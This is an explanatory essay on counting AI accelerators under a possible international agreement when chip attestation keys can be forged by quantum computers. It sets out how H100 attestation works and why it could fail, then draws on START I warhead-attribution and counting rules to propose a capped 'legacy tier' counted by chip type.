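# Counting AI chips that cannot be individually verified: rules from nuclear arms control

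## AI chips whose proof of identity can be forged

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200, are chips built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Large training runs need thousands of them and their supply chain is narrow, so people who study possible international agreements on AI often propose limiting the chips. A government that signed such an agreement would want to know how many accelerators the other parties own, where the chips are and how much they can compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to find out. Inspectors can visit data centers, count the chips and leave cameras behind. Or a monitoring body can query the chips over a network and check the cryptographic signature on each reply.

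The network method lets governments check chips without visits, but it depends on a secret key that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. A large quantum computer could work out that key, and anyone who has the key can sign replies for a chip that is somewhere else or no longer exists. Manufacturers can build stronger keys into future chips but cannot replace the keys in chips already in use.

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem. The United States and the Soviet Union limited warheads without having inspectors count each one. They counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads. Whether a similar rule could work for old AI chips depends first on what an inspector can still verify about a chip whose key can be forged.

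### How an H100 proves its identity

Attestation is a signed report, which someone can check remotely, of a chip's identity, settings and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip). Nvidia developed it for cloud customers. For example, a hospital that rents a GPU in someone else's building wants assurance that it is a genuine H100 with unaltered firmware before sending patient records there.

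At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different private key into each H100's fuses, which can be set only once. The company keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the chip holding the private key came from NVIDIA. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the later steps from patents and from traffic they intercepted between the chip and its driver. They conclude that only one security processor inside the GPU can read the private key.

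When the chip starts, boot code that nobody can alter loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware. The chip then derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of that firmware. It uses the fused key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. This ties the report to the firmware, since different firmware would yield a different attestation key.

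The verifier, a program that the customer or Nvidia runs, now has five certificates. Two come from the GPU, one for the attestation key and one for the fused identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up through Nvidia's provisioning and model certificates to a root certificate. Because a tampered driver could supply a false root, the verifier uses its own copy of the root instead. It then checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate.

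If the chain is valid, the verifier fetches the report. It contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a component or configuration, and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the report's signature, downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with those in the report. Any mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

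The report covers only identity, firmware and settings. To establish location as well, Scher and Thiergart discuss timing a chip's signed replies to servers in known places, which they expect to require new chips or an extra processor beside the existing ones. A government that relied on the report would also rely on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, publishes the reference fingerprints and runs the revocation server.

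### From the public key to the private key

Nvidia describes the H100's identity key as ECC-384, or elliptic-curve cryptography with 384-bit numbers. It gives the full scheme for switch components of its later GB200 system, which use the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) with the standard curve P-384 and the hash function SHA-384. The H100 probably uses the same combination.

An elliptic curve, in this use, is a finite set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone knows a starting point P. The private key is a secret whole number k, and the public key is the point Q = [k]P, the sum of k copies of P. Computing Q from k is quick. Recovering k from Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and ordinary computers have no practical way to solve it at this key length. Because of this difference, anyone who knows Q can check a signature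 that only someone who knows k can make.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that removes this difficulty. It uses the function f(u, v) = [u]P + [v]Q. Since Q = [k]P, the function's value is [u + vk]P, which repeats in a regular pattern that depends on k. An ordinary computer would have to search for a repetition among an astronomical number of inputs. A quantum computer can evaluate the function on a superposition of all the inputs and apply a Fourier transform to reveal the pattern, from which k can be calculated with ordinary arithmetic. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that this works for P-256, a 256-bit curve related to the one the H100 probably uses. The mathematics is settled, but it is still uncertain how large a machine the calculation needs and when somebody will build one.

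Published estimates count both logical and physical qubits. A logical qubit is a unit of quantum memory with its errors corrected. Engineers build each one from error-prone physical qubits, typically hundreds of them. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, a paper led by Google's quantum group, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking one 256-bit key would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operation that dominates the running time. A variant uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On superconducting hardware with one error in a thousand operations, either would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and would run in 18 to 23 minutes. An earlier design needed about 9 million physical qubits.

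Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits for fear of misuse and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have the circuits without revealing them. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) soon matched the result independently. Google's figures are for the curve that Bitcoin uses, but Schrottenloher also worked out a version for any curve of the same general family, which needs about 50% more gates but no more qubits. This matters for chips because using a different curve from that family would not protect them.

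It doesn't come from the longer key either. Babbush and colleagues give no figure for 384 bits, but they report that their method needs roughly 4.5 logical qubits per bit, so a 384-bit key would need about 1,730. The number of gates in each step grows with the square of the key length, and the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, so a 384-bit key should take three to four times as many gates as a 256-bit one. As a rough extrapolation, the running time would rise from about 20 minutes to somewhat over an hour.

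Slower kinds of hardware may need far fewer qubits. IonQ, which builds computers from trapped ions, has modeled recovering a 256-bit key in under 26 days with 20,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a lower minimum for neutral atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives figures of 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days for RSA-2048, an older and different signature scheme, on a third type of hardware.

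A machine that takes weeks to recover a chip's key would be fast enough to forge its identity. Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks that must finish within minutes, while a payment is in transit, from attacks on public keys that stay exposed for a long time. A chip's key is in the second group, because its public half is in a certificate and stays the same for the life of the chip. Speed does affect how many keys one machine can recover, from fourteen a year at 26 days each to nearly nine thousand at an hour each. Even fourteen might do a great deal of damage if they included the manufacturer's signing keys, because each of those is used to certify many chips, though the manufacturer can at least replace them.

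The estimates keep changing, mostly downward, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that those for elliptic curves have fallen particularly fast. In October 2026, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) described a circuit for the most demanding step that needs only 893 logical qubits and stays within Google's limit on gates. However, *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the leading estimate for RSA-2048, a million physical qubits, assumes that no qubits are defective. Google's elliptic-curve estimate assumes a similar architecture, so it may be too low for the same reason.

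These figures give the size and running time of a machine that would be a much larger version of processors Google has already demonstrated. Resource estimates cannot show how long the scaling will take, and a treaty should not depend on a guessed year. Babbush and colleagues describe the timeline of the threat as shifting and urge cryptocurrency communities to change their cryptography without delay.

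A state with a machine that could forge signatures would also have good reason to hide it. The parties to an agreement would therefore stop accepting signatures once they suspected that a rival had such a machine. That might happen well before anyone announced a working one, or some time after one existed.

### Why an update cannot replace the key

The US standards agency NIST has standardized a first batch of post-quantum signature schemes, which rest on mathematical problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. Nvidia could in principle write firmware that switches to one of these schemes, but no software can rewrite the chip's fused key, which Gu and colleagues call unique and immutable.

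An update could at most place a second key in rewritable memory. A remote verifier's only evidence that the new key belonged to that chip would be a signature made with the old key, so if the old key is suspect, the new one is too. Enrolling chips while everybody still trusts the old keys would avoid this problem, as would sending someone to handle each chip. But a key in rewritable memory lacks the protection that made the fused key worth trusting, and here the chip's owner has the best opportunity to copy it. The update would also need a trustworthy signature, and Babbush and colleagues list firmware updates among the things that elliptic-curve signatures now authenticate.

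An attacker could also copy a chip's key without a quantum computer, by opening the chip package and probing the circuits inside. Nvidia designed attestation to protect customers from a dishonest data-center operator, not to resist this kind of attack. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, report that the threat model excludes such attacks as highly impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company but weaker for a government that owns a hundred thousand of the chips, can sacrifice some of them and has a strategic reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart, who have this kind of adversary in mind, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against it. However, physical extraction yields keys one chip at a time and each attempt may destroy the chip, whereas a quantum computer would need only the public key.

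### What forgery destroys and what survives

With sound attestation and some method of timing the replies, a monitoring body could check remotely that a particular chip was still present, was at its declared location and was running approved firmware. A forged key would defeat all three checks, because a valid signature would show only that somebody had the key. The owner could move the chip to a secret site and have an ordinary computer at the declared site sign in its place. Or the owner could leave the chip where it was and alter its firmware, while the verifier still received a correct list of 64 fingerprints.

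An H100 whose proof of identity can be forged still sits in a rack, has the same memory and speed, draws power and gives off heat. Inspectors who enter the building can still count the chips, and the cameras they leave behind do not depend on any key inside the chips. Earlier records also keep some value. If a register of chips and their locations was compiled while the signatures were still good, and stored where nobody could alter it, it remains evidence of what each party owned on that day.

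Some of this surviving evidence is weaker than it looks. Power consumption can show that a hall full of accelerators is busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power alone what the chips are doing, especially if the owner is trying to disguise the work. Counts are also limited, because inspectors who find eight H100s in a server this year and eight next year cannot tell by signature whether they are the same eight. The owner may have moved the originals elsewhere and replaced them with others. Inspectors can still check the type of each chip and count the chips of that type in the room, but forgery prevents them from identifying individual chips. External seals or monitoring devices could partly restore that ability.

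Forgery also does not make undeclared chips harder to find. An accelerator that its owner never registered sends no reports, so attestation did not help to find it even when the keys were secure.

### Legacy chips

The H100 belongs to the generation that Nvidia calls Hopper. Earlier generations never had the full procedure, so its failure matters less for them. According to Nvidia, Volta chips authenticated their firmware, Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions, and Hopper was the first to have the on-chip root of trust and attested boot described above. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also dates confidential computing, the feature that attestation serves, to Hopper. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a technical reference for the verification service, accepts either Ampere or Hopper as the architecture in a report,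 so some Ampere chips evidently have some form of attestation. But the A100, an Ampere chip, lacks the complete chain from fused key to measured firmware.

Newer chips may have the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, also have a private signing key fused at manufacture, but it does not name the signature scheme. If the scheme uses elliptic curves, as in the switch components of the GB200, Blackwell chips will be open to the same forgery as the H100, and the number of affected chips will grow until a generation with post-quantum keys replaces them in production.

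A *legacy chip* is an accelerator already in use that either never had attestation or has attestation an outsider could forge and a built-in key nobody can replace. A *trusted chip* is one whose attestation the parties to an agreement still accept. The distinction is partly political, because an H100 would become a legacy chip as soon as the parties stopped trusting its signature, even if the chip itself had not changed.

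Suppose an agreement limits each party's total computing power. The parties can count trusted chips using the chips' own reports, but they need another rule for the millions of accelerators that predate any repair. Taking each owner's word would leave the limit with little meaning, and excluding these legacy chips from the total would give every government a reason to hoard them. The parties could agree to scrap the old chips, switch them off or keep them under guard, though each option has drawbacks. Or they could put them in a *legacy tier*, a separately capped category of chips that owners declare and the agreement counts by type. The tier would rely only on the chips' type and number, which can be established even if their identities are forged.

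No international agreement contains such a tier, and there appears to be no published proposal for one. The nearest precedents are in nuclear arms control.

### Terms from nuclear arms control

A *ballistic missile* is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. It flies from a *launcher*, which may be an underground silo, a heavy vehicle or a tube in a submarine. The warhead, the part that explodes, travels inside a *reentry vehicle*, a shell that protects it from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. From about 1970 both superpowers fitted missiles with several reentry vehicles and could aim each at a different target. Such a missile may look the same from outside whether it carries three warheads or ten. A *heavy bomber* is a long-range aircraft that can deliver nuclear bombs or cruise missiles, and ground crews can change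 its load between flights.

Each side monitored the other from outside, chiefly by satellite, using what were called *national technical means*. Each could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers this way, but could not see under the nose cone of a missile. *On-site inspection*, in which one country's inspectors visit the other's bases, allowed a closer look at a limited number of items. START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty that the two countries signed in 1991, combined both kinds of monitoring with attribution, a rule that counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads.

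## How START I counted warheads that were not seen

START I limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each. The negotiators agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and bomber, so each government could calculate the other's total by counting its launchers and bombers, without having to find the warheads themselves.

### Warheads and reentry vehicles

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a commentary by US officials available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that a "warhead" in START I is a unit of account, while the physical object on the missile is a reentry vehicle. Each reentry vehicle counts as one warhead, but a missile can be attributed more warheads than it has reentry vehicles on board, and only the attributed number counts toward the treaty's limits.

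Article II, reproduced in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads. Of those warheads, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on the heaviest land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile ones. The parties had seven years to reach these levels. Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, so the limit required cuts of 43 and 42 percent. These percentages refer to the warheads counted under those rules, known as accountable totals. The US commentary warns that the number of weapons actually deployed would be different.

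For missile types that were already deployed in 1991, the two governments wrote down a number for each. They had settled almost all of these numbers at a summit in December 1987. The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992) gives the American Minuteman III three warheads, the Peacekeeper ten and the submarine-launched Trident II eight. On the Soviet side, the SS-18 counts for ten, the SS-19 for six and the SS-25 for one. (These are the American names for Soviet missiles. An N, as in SS-N-18, marks a missile launched from a submarine.)

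The warhead numbers were in a memorandum that also listed each side's missiles, launchers and bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that most of that data was only one party's declaration, which the other party could dispute later. But both parties had agreed to the warhead numbers for existing missile types, so neither could later dispute how many warheads an SS-18 counted for.

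Agreement mattered more than physical accuracy. Some Soviet SS-11 missiles carried three reentry vehicles but could not aim them at separate targets. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the parties made an exception and counted every SS-11 as carrying one warhead.

The attributed number was also a ceiling. Article V prohibited a party from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number, and from raising that number later. No missile could have more than ten reentry vehicles. A missile could therefore carry fewer warheads than it was counted as carrying but, with exceptions like the SS-11, could not legally carry more.

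### New types and the 40 percent rule

The negotiators could not agree on numbers for missiles that did not exist yet, so they wrote a procedure for setting them. Each missile of a new type would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles its owner had ever flight-tested on that type. If one test flight released six, every missile of that type would count as carrying six, even if it carried only two.

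This rule had two loopholes. The first allowed a country to test how many reentry vehicles a missile could deliver without releasing them all. A missile with several reentry vehicles usually carries them on a small maneuvering stage, which points toward one target, releases a reentry vehicle, and turns toward the next. A country could practice ten of these maneuvers while releasing only two reentry vehicles, and would then know that the missile could deliver ten. The treaty therefore added the number of reentry vehicles released in a test to the number of release maneuvers performed without releasing anything. Maneuvers for releasing decoys did not count if they looked different from those for releasing reentry vehicles.

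The second loophole was to test a large missile with very few reentry vehicles and add more in a crisis. To close it, the negotiators set a minimum based on the missile's *throw-weight*, roughly the weight of payload that its main stages can send toward a target. The minimum was 40 percent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. In symbols, if *T* is the largest number tested, *W* the throw-weight and *m* the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle, the attributed number is

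max(*T*, ⌊0.4*W*/*m*⌋).

The US commentary gives the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and dividing by 100 gives 4.4, so the missile counts for at least four warheads. It would still count for four if its owner had tested it with two warheads, but for six if its owner had tested it with six.

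The figure of 40 percent was a compromise. In modern designs, about half the throw-weight goes to reentry vehicles and the rest to fuel, guidance and the release mechanism. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would count for five warheads. But some Soviet missiles were less efficient, and the Soviet negotiators insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would be counted as having more warheads than it could carry. The minimum was therefore deliberately low, meant to prevent a country from claiming an absurdly small number rather than to estimate the missile's full capacity.

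Both rules depended on each side being able to observe the other's missile tests. START I required each party to broadcast the measurements its missiles made in flight, mostly without encryption, and to hand over recordings afterward. It also banned concealment at test ranges that would hinder the other side's monitoring. The information helped each government work out a missile's throw-weight and count its release maneuvers.

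The 40 percent rule did not automatically cover a missile with a payload section of a "fundamentally new design". A joint commission would decide whether the rule applied, and until then the missile would count as carrying the largest number of warheads tested on it. To limit this exception, the treaty allowed each side no more than two such types.

### Empty launchers and closed canisters

The negotiators chose to multiply the attributed number of warheads by the number of launchers instead of the number of missiles. The former US diplomat Steven Pifer (2010) gives two reasons in *New START*: launchers were easier to monitor, and both sides built extra missiles for tests and as spares.

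Satellite images can show a silo but not whether there is a missile inside it. Under Article III, each deployed launcher was therefore "considered to contain" one deployed missile, so a party could not lower its count by saying that a silo was empty. A missile removed for maintenance and kept at the same base still counted as part of its silo, so it was not counted twice.

A new silo counted once its builders finished digging and pouring concrete, or twelve months after they broke ground, whichever came first. Missile tubes on a submarine counted from the day the submarine was launched. As a result, the Russian data for January 2009 include 36 tubes and 216 warheads for the Bulava, a new submarine missile, although Pifer describes it as still in development more than a year later.

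The treaty made a similar presumption about the sealed launch canisters in which Soviet land-based missiles traveled. A canister counted as full from the time it left the factory with a missile inside until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. The exceptions were canisters on museum display and canisters containing a training model. US officials saw a difficulty with the training models, because a satellite cannot tell a canister holding one from a canister holding a real missile. If such a canister turned up at an undeclared site, they expected its owner to help establish what was inside, perhaps by inviting the other side to look.

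These presumptions held even when both sides knew that a launcher was empty. The US Navy planned to remove the missiles from two old Poseidon submarines and convert them to carry combat swimmers. Twice a year, the Soviet Union could ask for each submarine's tubes to be opened to confirm that the missiles were gone. Each submarine's 16 tubes would still count as 160 warheads until the Navy destroyed the tubes by the agreed procedure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists 320 Poseidon warheads in July 1998, which matches the count for two such submarines.

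Ukraine inherited Soviet missiles and bombers in 1991 and sent all the nuclear warheads to Russia. START I still counted 866 warheads in Ukraine in July 1998, because the missiles and bombers that had carried warheads were still there.

A government that wanted a lower count therefore had to destroy or convert launchers in ways that the treaty prescribed and the other side could confirm. This rule was expensive to follow and inflated the totals for years, but it meant that nobody had to judge whether an empty silo would stay empty.

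### Why bombers counted for less than they carried

Bombers needed different rules because their loads change between flights. The treaty distinguished bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles from other nuclear bombers. The later section on types explains how inspectors told them apart. Each American bomber equipped for these missiles counted as ten warheads, up to 150 aircraft. Each Soviet one counted as eight, up to 180 aircraft. Every other nuclear bomber counted as one, however many bombs it could hold.

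START I counted each cruise missile bomber as carrying half the missiles it was allowed to carry. The limit was 20 missiles for an American bomber and 16 for a Soviet one. If all 150 American bombers carried 20 missiles each, the accountable total would leave out 1,500 weapons. If all 180 Soviet bombers carried 16 each, it would leave out 1,440. US officials pointed out that the two amounts were roughly comparable, which helps to explain why the numbers of aircraft differed. A United States exactly at the limit of 6,000 could thus legally have had 7,500 weapons, not counting the extra bombs on its other aircraft.

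The undercount was American policy. Pifer explains that US negotiators pressed for bombers to count for less than missiles because bombers are slower, can be called back after takeoff and have to get past air defenses, which the treaty did not limit. A country planning a surprise attack would therefore prefer missiles. Because a warhead on a bomber used up less of the limit than a warhead on a missile, both sides had a reason to keep more of their weapons on aircraft.

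The Soviet side worried about how many cruise missiles this left uncounted, and the thresholds of 150 and 180 were the compromise. Each bomber above the threshold counted for the largest number of cruise missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry, which was 12 for an American B-52G and 20 for a B-52H. The higher rate already mattered in September 1990, when the United States had 1,968 warheads attributed to B-52s with cruise missiles, more than the 1,500 that 150 aircraft would have accounted for at ten each.

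### Downloading

If each missile counts as a fixed number of warheads, a country gets no credit for removing some of them, which is called *downloading*. START I allowed some credit but restricted it, because downloading is easy to reverse. Pifer notes that a Trident II carrying three warheads instead of eight has room for five more.

Each side could lower its attributed numbers by up to 1,250 warheads in total at any one time. The United States could do this for the Minuteman III and two other existing types, and the Soviet Union for the SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and two others. Each side's reductions on its two other types could not exceed 500 warheads in total or four on any one missile. The treaty excluded the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, which still counted as ten warheads. Attributed numbers for new types could not be lowered.

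Further conditions made cheating harder or less useful:

- Land-based missiles of one type but with different attributed numbers could not share a base. An inspector at a given base therefore had only one number to apply to each type.
- Submarine missiles of one type but with different numbers could not operate from bases on the same ocean.
- If a party lowered a missile's number by more than two, it had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one. For the Minuteman III this applied to any reduction.
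- After downloading an existing land-based type other than the Minuteman III to six warheads, for example, a party could not deploy a new land-based type that counted for more than six. A similar rule covered submarine missiles.

The platform requirement was weaker than it sounds, because the treaty does not define a reentry vehicle platform and the negotiators did not try to agree on what had to be destroyed. Each party decided for itself, and the treaty provided no way to verify the destruction. US officials say this in the commentary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

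The SS-N-18 missile was a test of how far the parties would rely on a declaration. In 1987 they had agreed to count it as seven warheads. Late in 1990 the Soviet Union said it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the platforms built for seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to the US secretary of state, adding that the new front ends could not carry more than three. The United States accepted the lower number, but the four warheads removed from each missile counted against the Soviet allowance of 1,250 removed warheads. The data for 1990 show 672 warheads on SS-N-18s, or 224 missiles with three each. Removing four from each used 896 of the allowance and left 354 for other missiles.

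### What inspectors checked

Nobody verified the destruction of the old platforms, but inspectors could look at the missiles. START I gave each side ten reentry vehicle inspections a year to confirm that a missile held no more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. If a missile counted for three, an inspector could find two on it without any violation, but four would be a violation.

Ten inspections a year are few for a force of several hundred missiles, but they can detect widespread cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that a country had overloaded one missile in ten and that each inspection covered one missile chosen at random. The chance that all ten inspections would miss the overloaded missiles is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of catching the country within a year and about a 96 percent chance within three years.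 They would be much less likely to find cheating limited to a handful of missiles, but a handful would change little in a force of thousands of warheads.

Another 15 inspections a year checked that declared sites held the numbers and types of weapons listed in the parties' data, which were updated every six months. The negotiators also tried to prevent either side from avoiding inspections or having too many sites for inspectors to cover. Submarines in dry dock were exempt from reentry vehicle inspections, so each side could have only two in dry dock near any submarine base. Each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair sites for missiles. US officials wrote that if the number of sites were unlimited, a fixed quota of inspections would give no confidence that a party was observing the limits on missiles in storage.

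The parties therefore had some checks on the attributed warhead numbers without having to establish the real number on every missile, which would have taken far more intrusive inspections. Satellites could be used to count launchers, test data supported the numbers attributed to new missile types, and inspectors sampled missiles for overloading.

### Adding up one total

The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) gives the data for January 1, 2009, in the treaty's last year. Readers can recalculate Russia's total from it line by line.

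| Type | Deployed launchers or aircraft | Warheads attributed to each | Accountable warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 104 | 10 | 1,040 |
| SS-19 | 120 | 6 | 720 |
| SS-25 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| RS-12M Variant 2, silo and mobile | 65 | 1 | 65 |
| SS-N-18 | 96 | 3 | 288 |
| SS-N-20 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| SS-N-23 | 96 | 4 | 384 |
| RSM-56 (Bulava) | 36 | 6 | 216 |
| Bear bombers | 63 | 8 | 504 |
| Blackjack bombers | 14 | 8 | 112 |
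| **Total** | **814** | | **3,909** |

The multiplication gives exactly the official figure of 3,909, and anyone who has the list of numbers and can count launchers and aircraft can repeat it. The 104 SS-18s account for more than a quarter of the warheads but only an eighth of the launchers and aircraft, so an error in the number agreed for one powerful type would change the total far more than miscounting a few launchers.

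The American total was 5,576 warheads, with 1,250 on land-based missiles, 3,264 on submarine missiles and 1,062 on bombers. The data list 550 Minuteman III missiles, which would count for 1,650 warheads at three each, so the United States had taken credit for downloading 400. Downloading also reduced the count for each of the 96 Trident I missiles from eight warheads to six.

### Accountable and actual warheads in 2009

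By the end of the treaty, these totals far exceeded the number of warheads actually deployed. In July 2009, according to Pifer, the United States had more than 5,900 accountable warheads but deployed only about 2,200. Russia had almost 3,900 accountable warheads, and most analysts put the real number at 2,600 to 2,700.

Pifer attributes the American gap to three causes. The United States had removed many more warheads from its missiles than the treaty gave it credit for. Some bombers, such as the B-1, still counted after being converted to carry only conventional weapons. And some launchers were "phantoms", including 50 empty Minuteman III silos that still counted for three warheads each. The first effect was large for the Trident II, whose 336 launchers counted for 2,688 warheads in January 2009, more than the United States actually had deployed on all its missiles and bombers.

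Relabeling empty silos could even raise the total. When the American count rose between January and July, a reply on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2009) explained that the United States had listed 50 empty Peacekeeper silos as Minuteman silos in January and as Peacekeeper silos again in July. A Peacekeeper counted for ten warheads and a Minuteman III for at most three, so relabeling the silos added at least 350 accountable warheads, enough to explain the whole increase, even though no missile had moved.

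The Russian data show the opposite effect. In the first half of 2009, by the website's estimate, Russia withdrew nine SS-18s and two SS-19s, which together could carry 102 warheads. Its accountable total fell by only about ten over the same period, presumably because Russia had not yet destroyed most of the silos.

Estimates of the real Russian force were uncertain. In October 2009 the website calculated that Russia's missiles and bombers could carry 2,683 warheads, including those on submarines under repair. It put the number in operational use at 2,528 but described even this as too high, because it assumed a full load of 16 cruise missiles on every bomber of one model. Two months earlier Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces had given a figure of 2,822, also counting submarines under repair.

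Under START I's counting rules, the United States had about 2,000 more warheads than Russia, though it probably had several hundred fewer in reality. Attribution had kept both countries below the agreed ceiling, since overcounting missiles can only make a limit stricter. But the accountable totals were a poor guide to which side was stronger, because the error depended on how each country had reduced its forces, and the United States had mostly done so by emptying missiles and leaving them in place, which the rules barely recognized.

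### Why New START counted missile warheads individually

Under the next treaty, New START, signed in April 2010, the two countries stopped attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) describes its limit as 1,550 deployed warheads, counting the actual number on missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber. Pifer traces the change mainly to American plans. The US Navy puts different numbers of warheads on different Trident II missiles, so counting eight for each would have greatly overstated the total.

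New START also dropped the presumption that every launcher is full. When a Trident submarine went into a long overhaul and its crew removed the missiles, its 24 tubes became "non-deployed." They still counted toward the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, but not toward the limit of 700 deployed ones, and they added nothing to the warhead count. Bombers and submarines converted to conventional weapons no longer counted at all, subject to inspections to confirm the conversion.

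New START counted warheads more accurately than START I, but this required more inspection. Under START I, inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more warheads than the number set for its type. Under New START, the number could differ from one missile to the next, so the count relied much more on inspections of individual missiles. The parties agreed to more inspections for this purpose than START I had allowed.

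Critics in the United States objected that New START weakened verification by letting each side encrypt the data from most missile tests and ending permanent monitoring at the Russian missile factory in Votkinsk. Pifer replies that the parties to START I needed test data partly to determine whether a missile was a new type and how many warheads it could carry. A treaty that counts the warheads actually on board does not require data on the largest number ever tested. He adds that some of these critics had supported the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no verification provisions.

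Another objection was that any conventional warheads the United States put on its ballistic missiles would use up part of the 1,550 limit, because New START counted every warhead on a ballistic missile as nuclear. Pifer answers that telling the two kinds apart would have required far more intrusive inspections, and that the United States had no firm plans for such weapons and would need only a few. An earlier American idea involved at most 28 warheads. The negotiators accepted a small overcount to avoid inspections that neither military would have welcomed.

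New START still counted each bomber as a fixed number of warheads, but the number was lower than under START I. A B-52 equipped for 20 cruise missiles went from counting as ten warheads to counting as one. Pifer calls the rule somewhat arbitrary but explains why the negotiators could not count actual loads for bombers too. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would normally have found none, and the bombers would have counted as zero.

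## Assigning a fixed amount of computing power to each chip type

Negotiators could apply START I's arithmetic to legacy chips. Inspectors would count the chips of each type, and the parties would agree beforehand how many units of computing power one chip of that type adds. If a party has *n* chips of a type and each counts for *u* units, then

accountable total = sum over all types of (*n* × *u*).

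The agreement would cap this total and list each type's units in a schedule, so nobody would have to measure an individual chip.

US export controls already require a sum of this kind. *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, requires a company applying to export AI chips to add up the processing performance of every chip in its application, separately for each country that has an allocation. The allocations came from the BIS *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which was meant to steer large clusters of chips toward countries with a low risk of diversion. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists the framework as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, but the instruction to add up the chips was still in the regulations in August 2026.

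A country's allocation also excluded chips it had made itself and chips located there for specially authorized companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a public dashboard would compare each country's licensed imports with its allocation, so a country could have had much more computing power than the dashboard showed.

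### Three possible units

The simplest unit for a cap is the chip. Inspectors can count chips without a schedule that assigns computing power to each type, but a cap of 50,000 chips would allow either 50,000 A100s or 50,000 B200s, and the B200s can do about seven times as much arithmetic. Owners would fill the cap with their most powerful chips. The cap would also have to define a chip, because a B200 package contains two large pieces of silicon that work as one and could be counted as one chip or two.

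An *H100-equivalent* is the computing power of one H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same unit for buildings and equates a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

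A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on which number formats are used in the comparison. AI chips work with numbers of different lengths, measured in bits, and run faster on shorter ones. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 when both use 16-bit numbers. If each chip uses its fastest floating-point format, 4 bits on the B200 and 8 on the H100, the ratio is about 4.5. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would have to specify which comparison to use.

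*Total processing performance*, or TPP, avoids most of this ambiguity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step computes A × B + C, the basic operation of a neural network, and datasheets conventionally count it as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer number in the multiplication.

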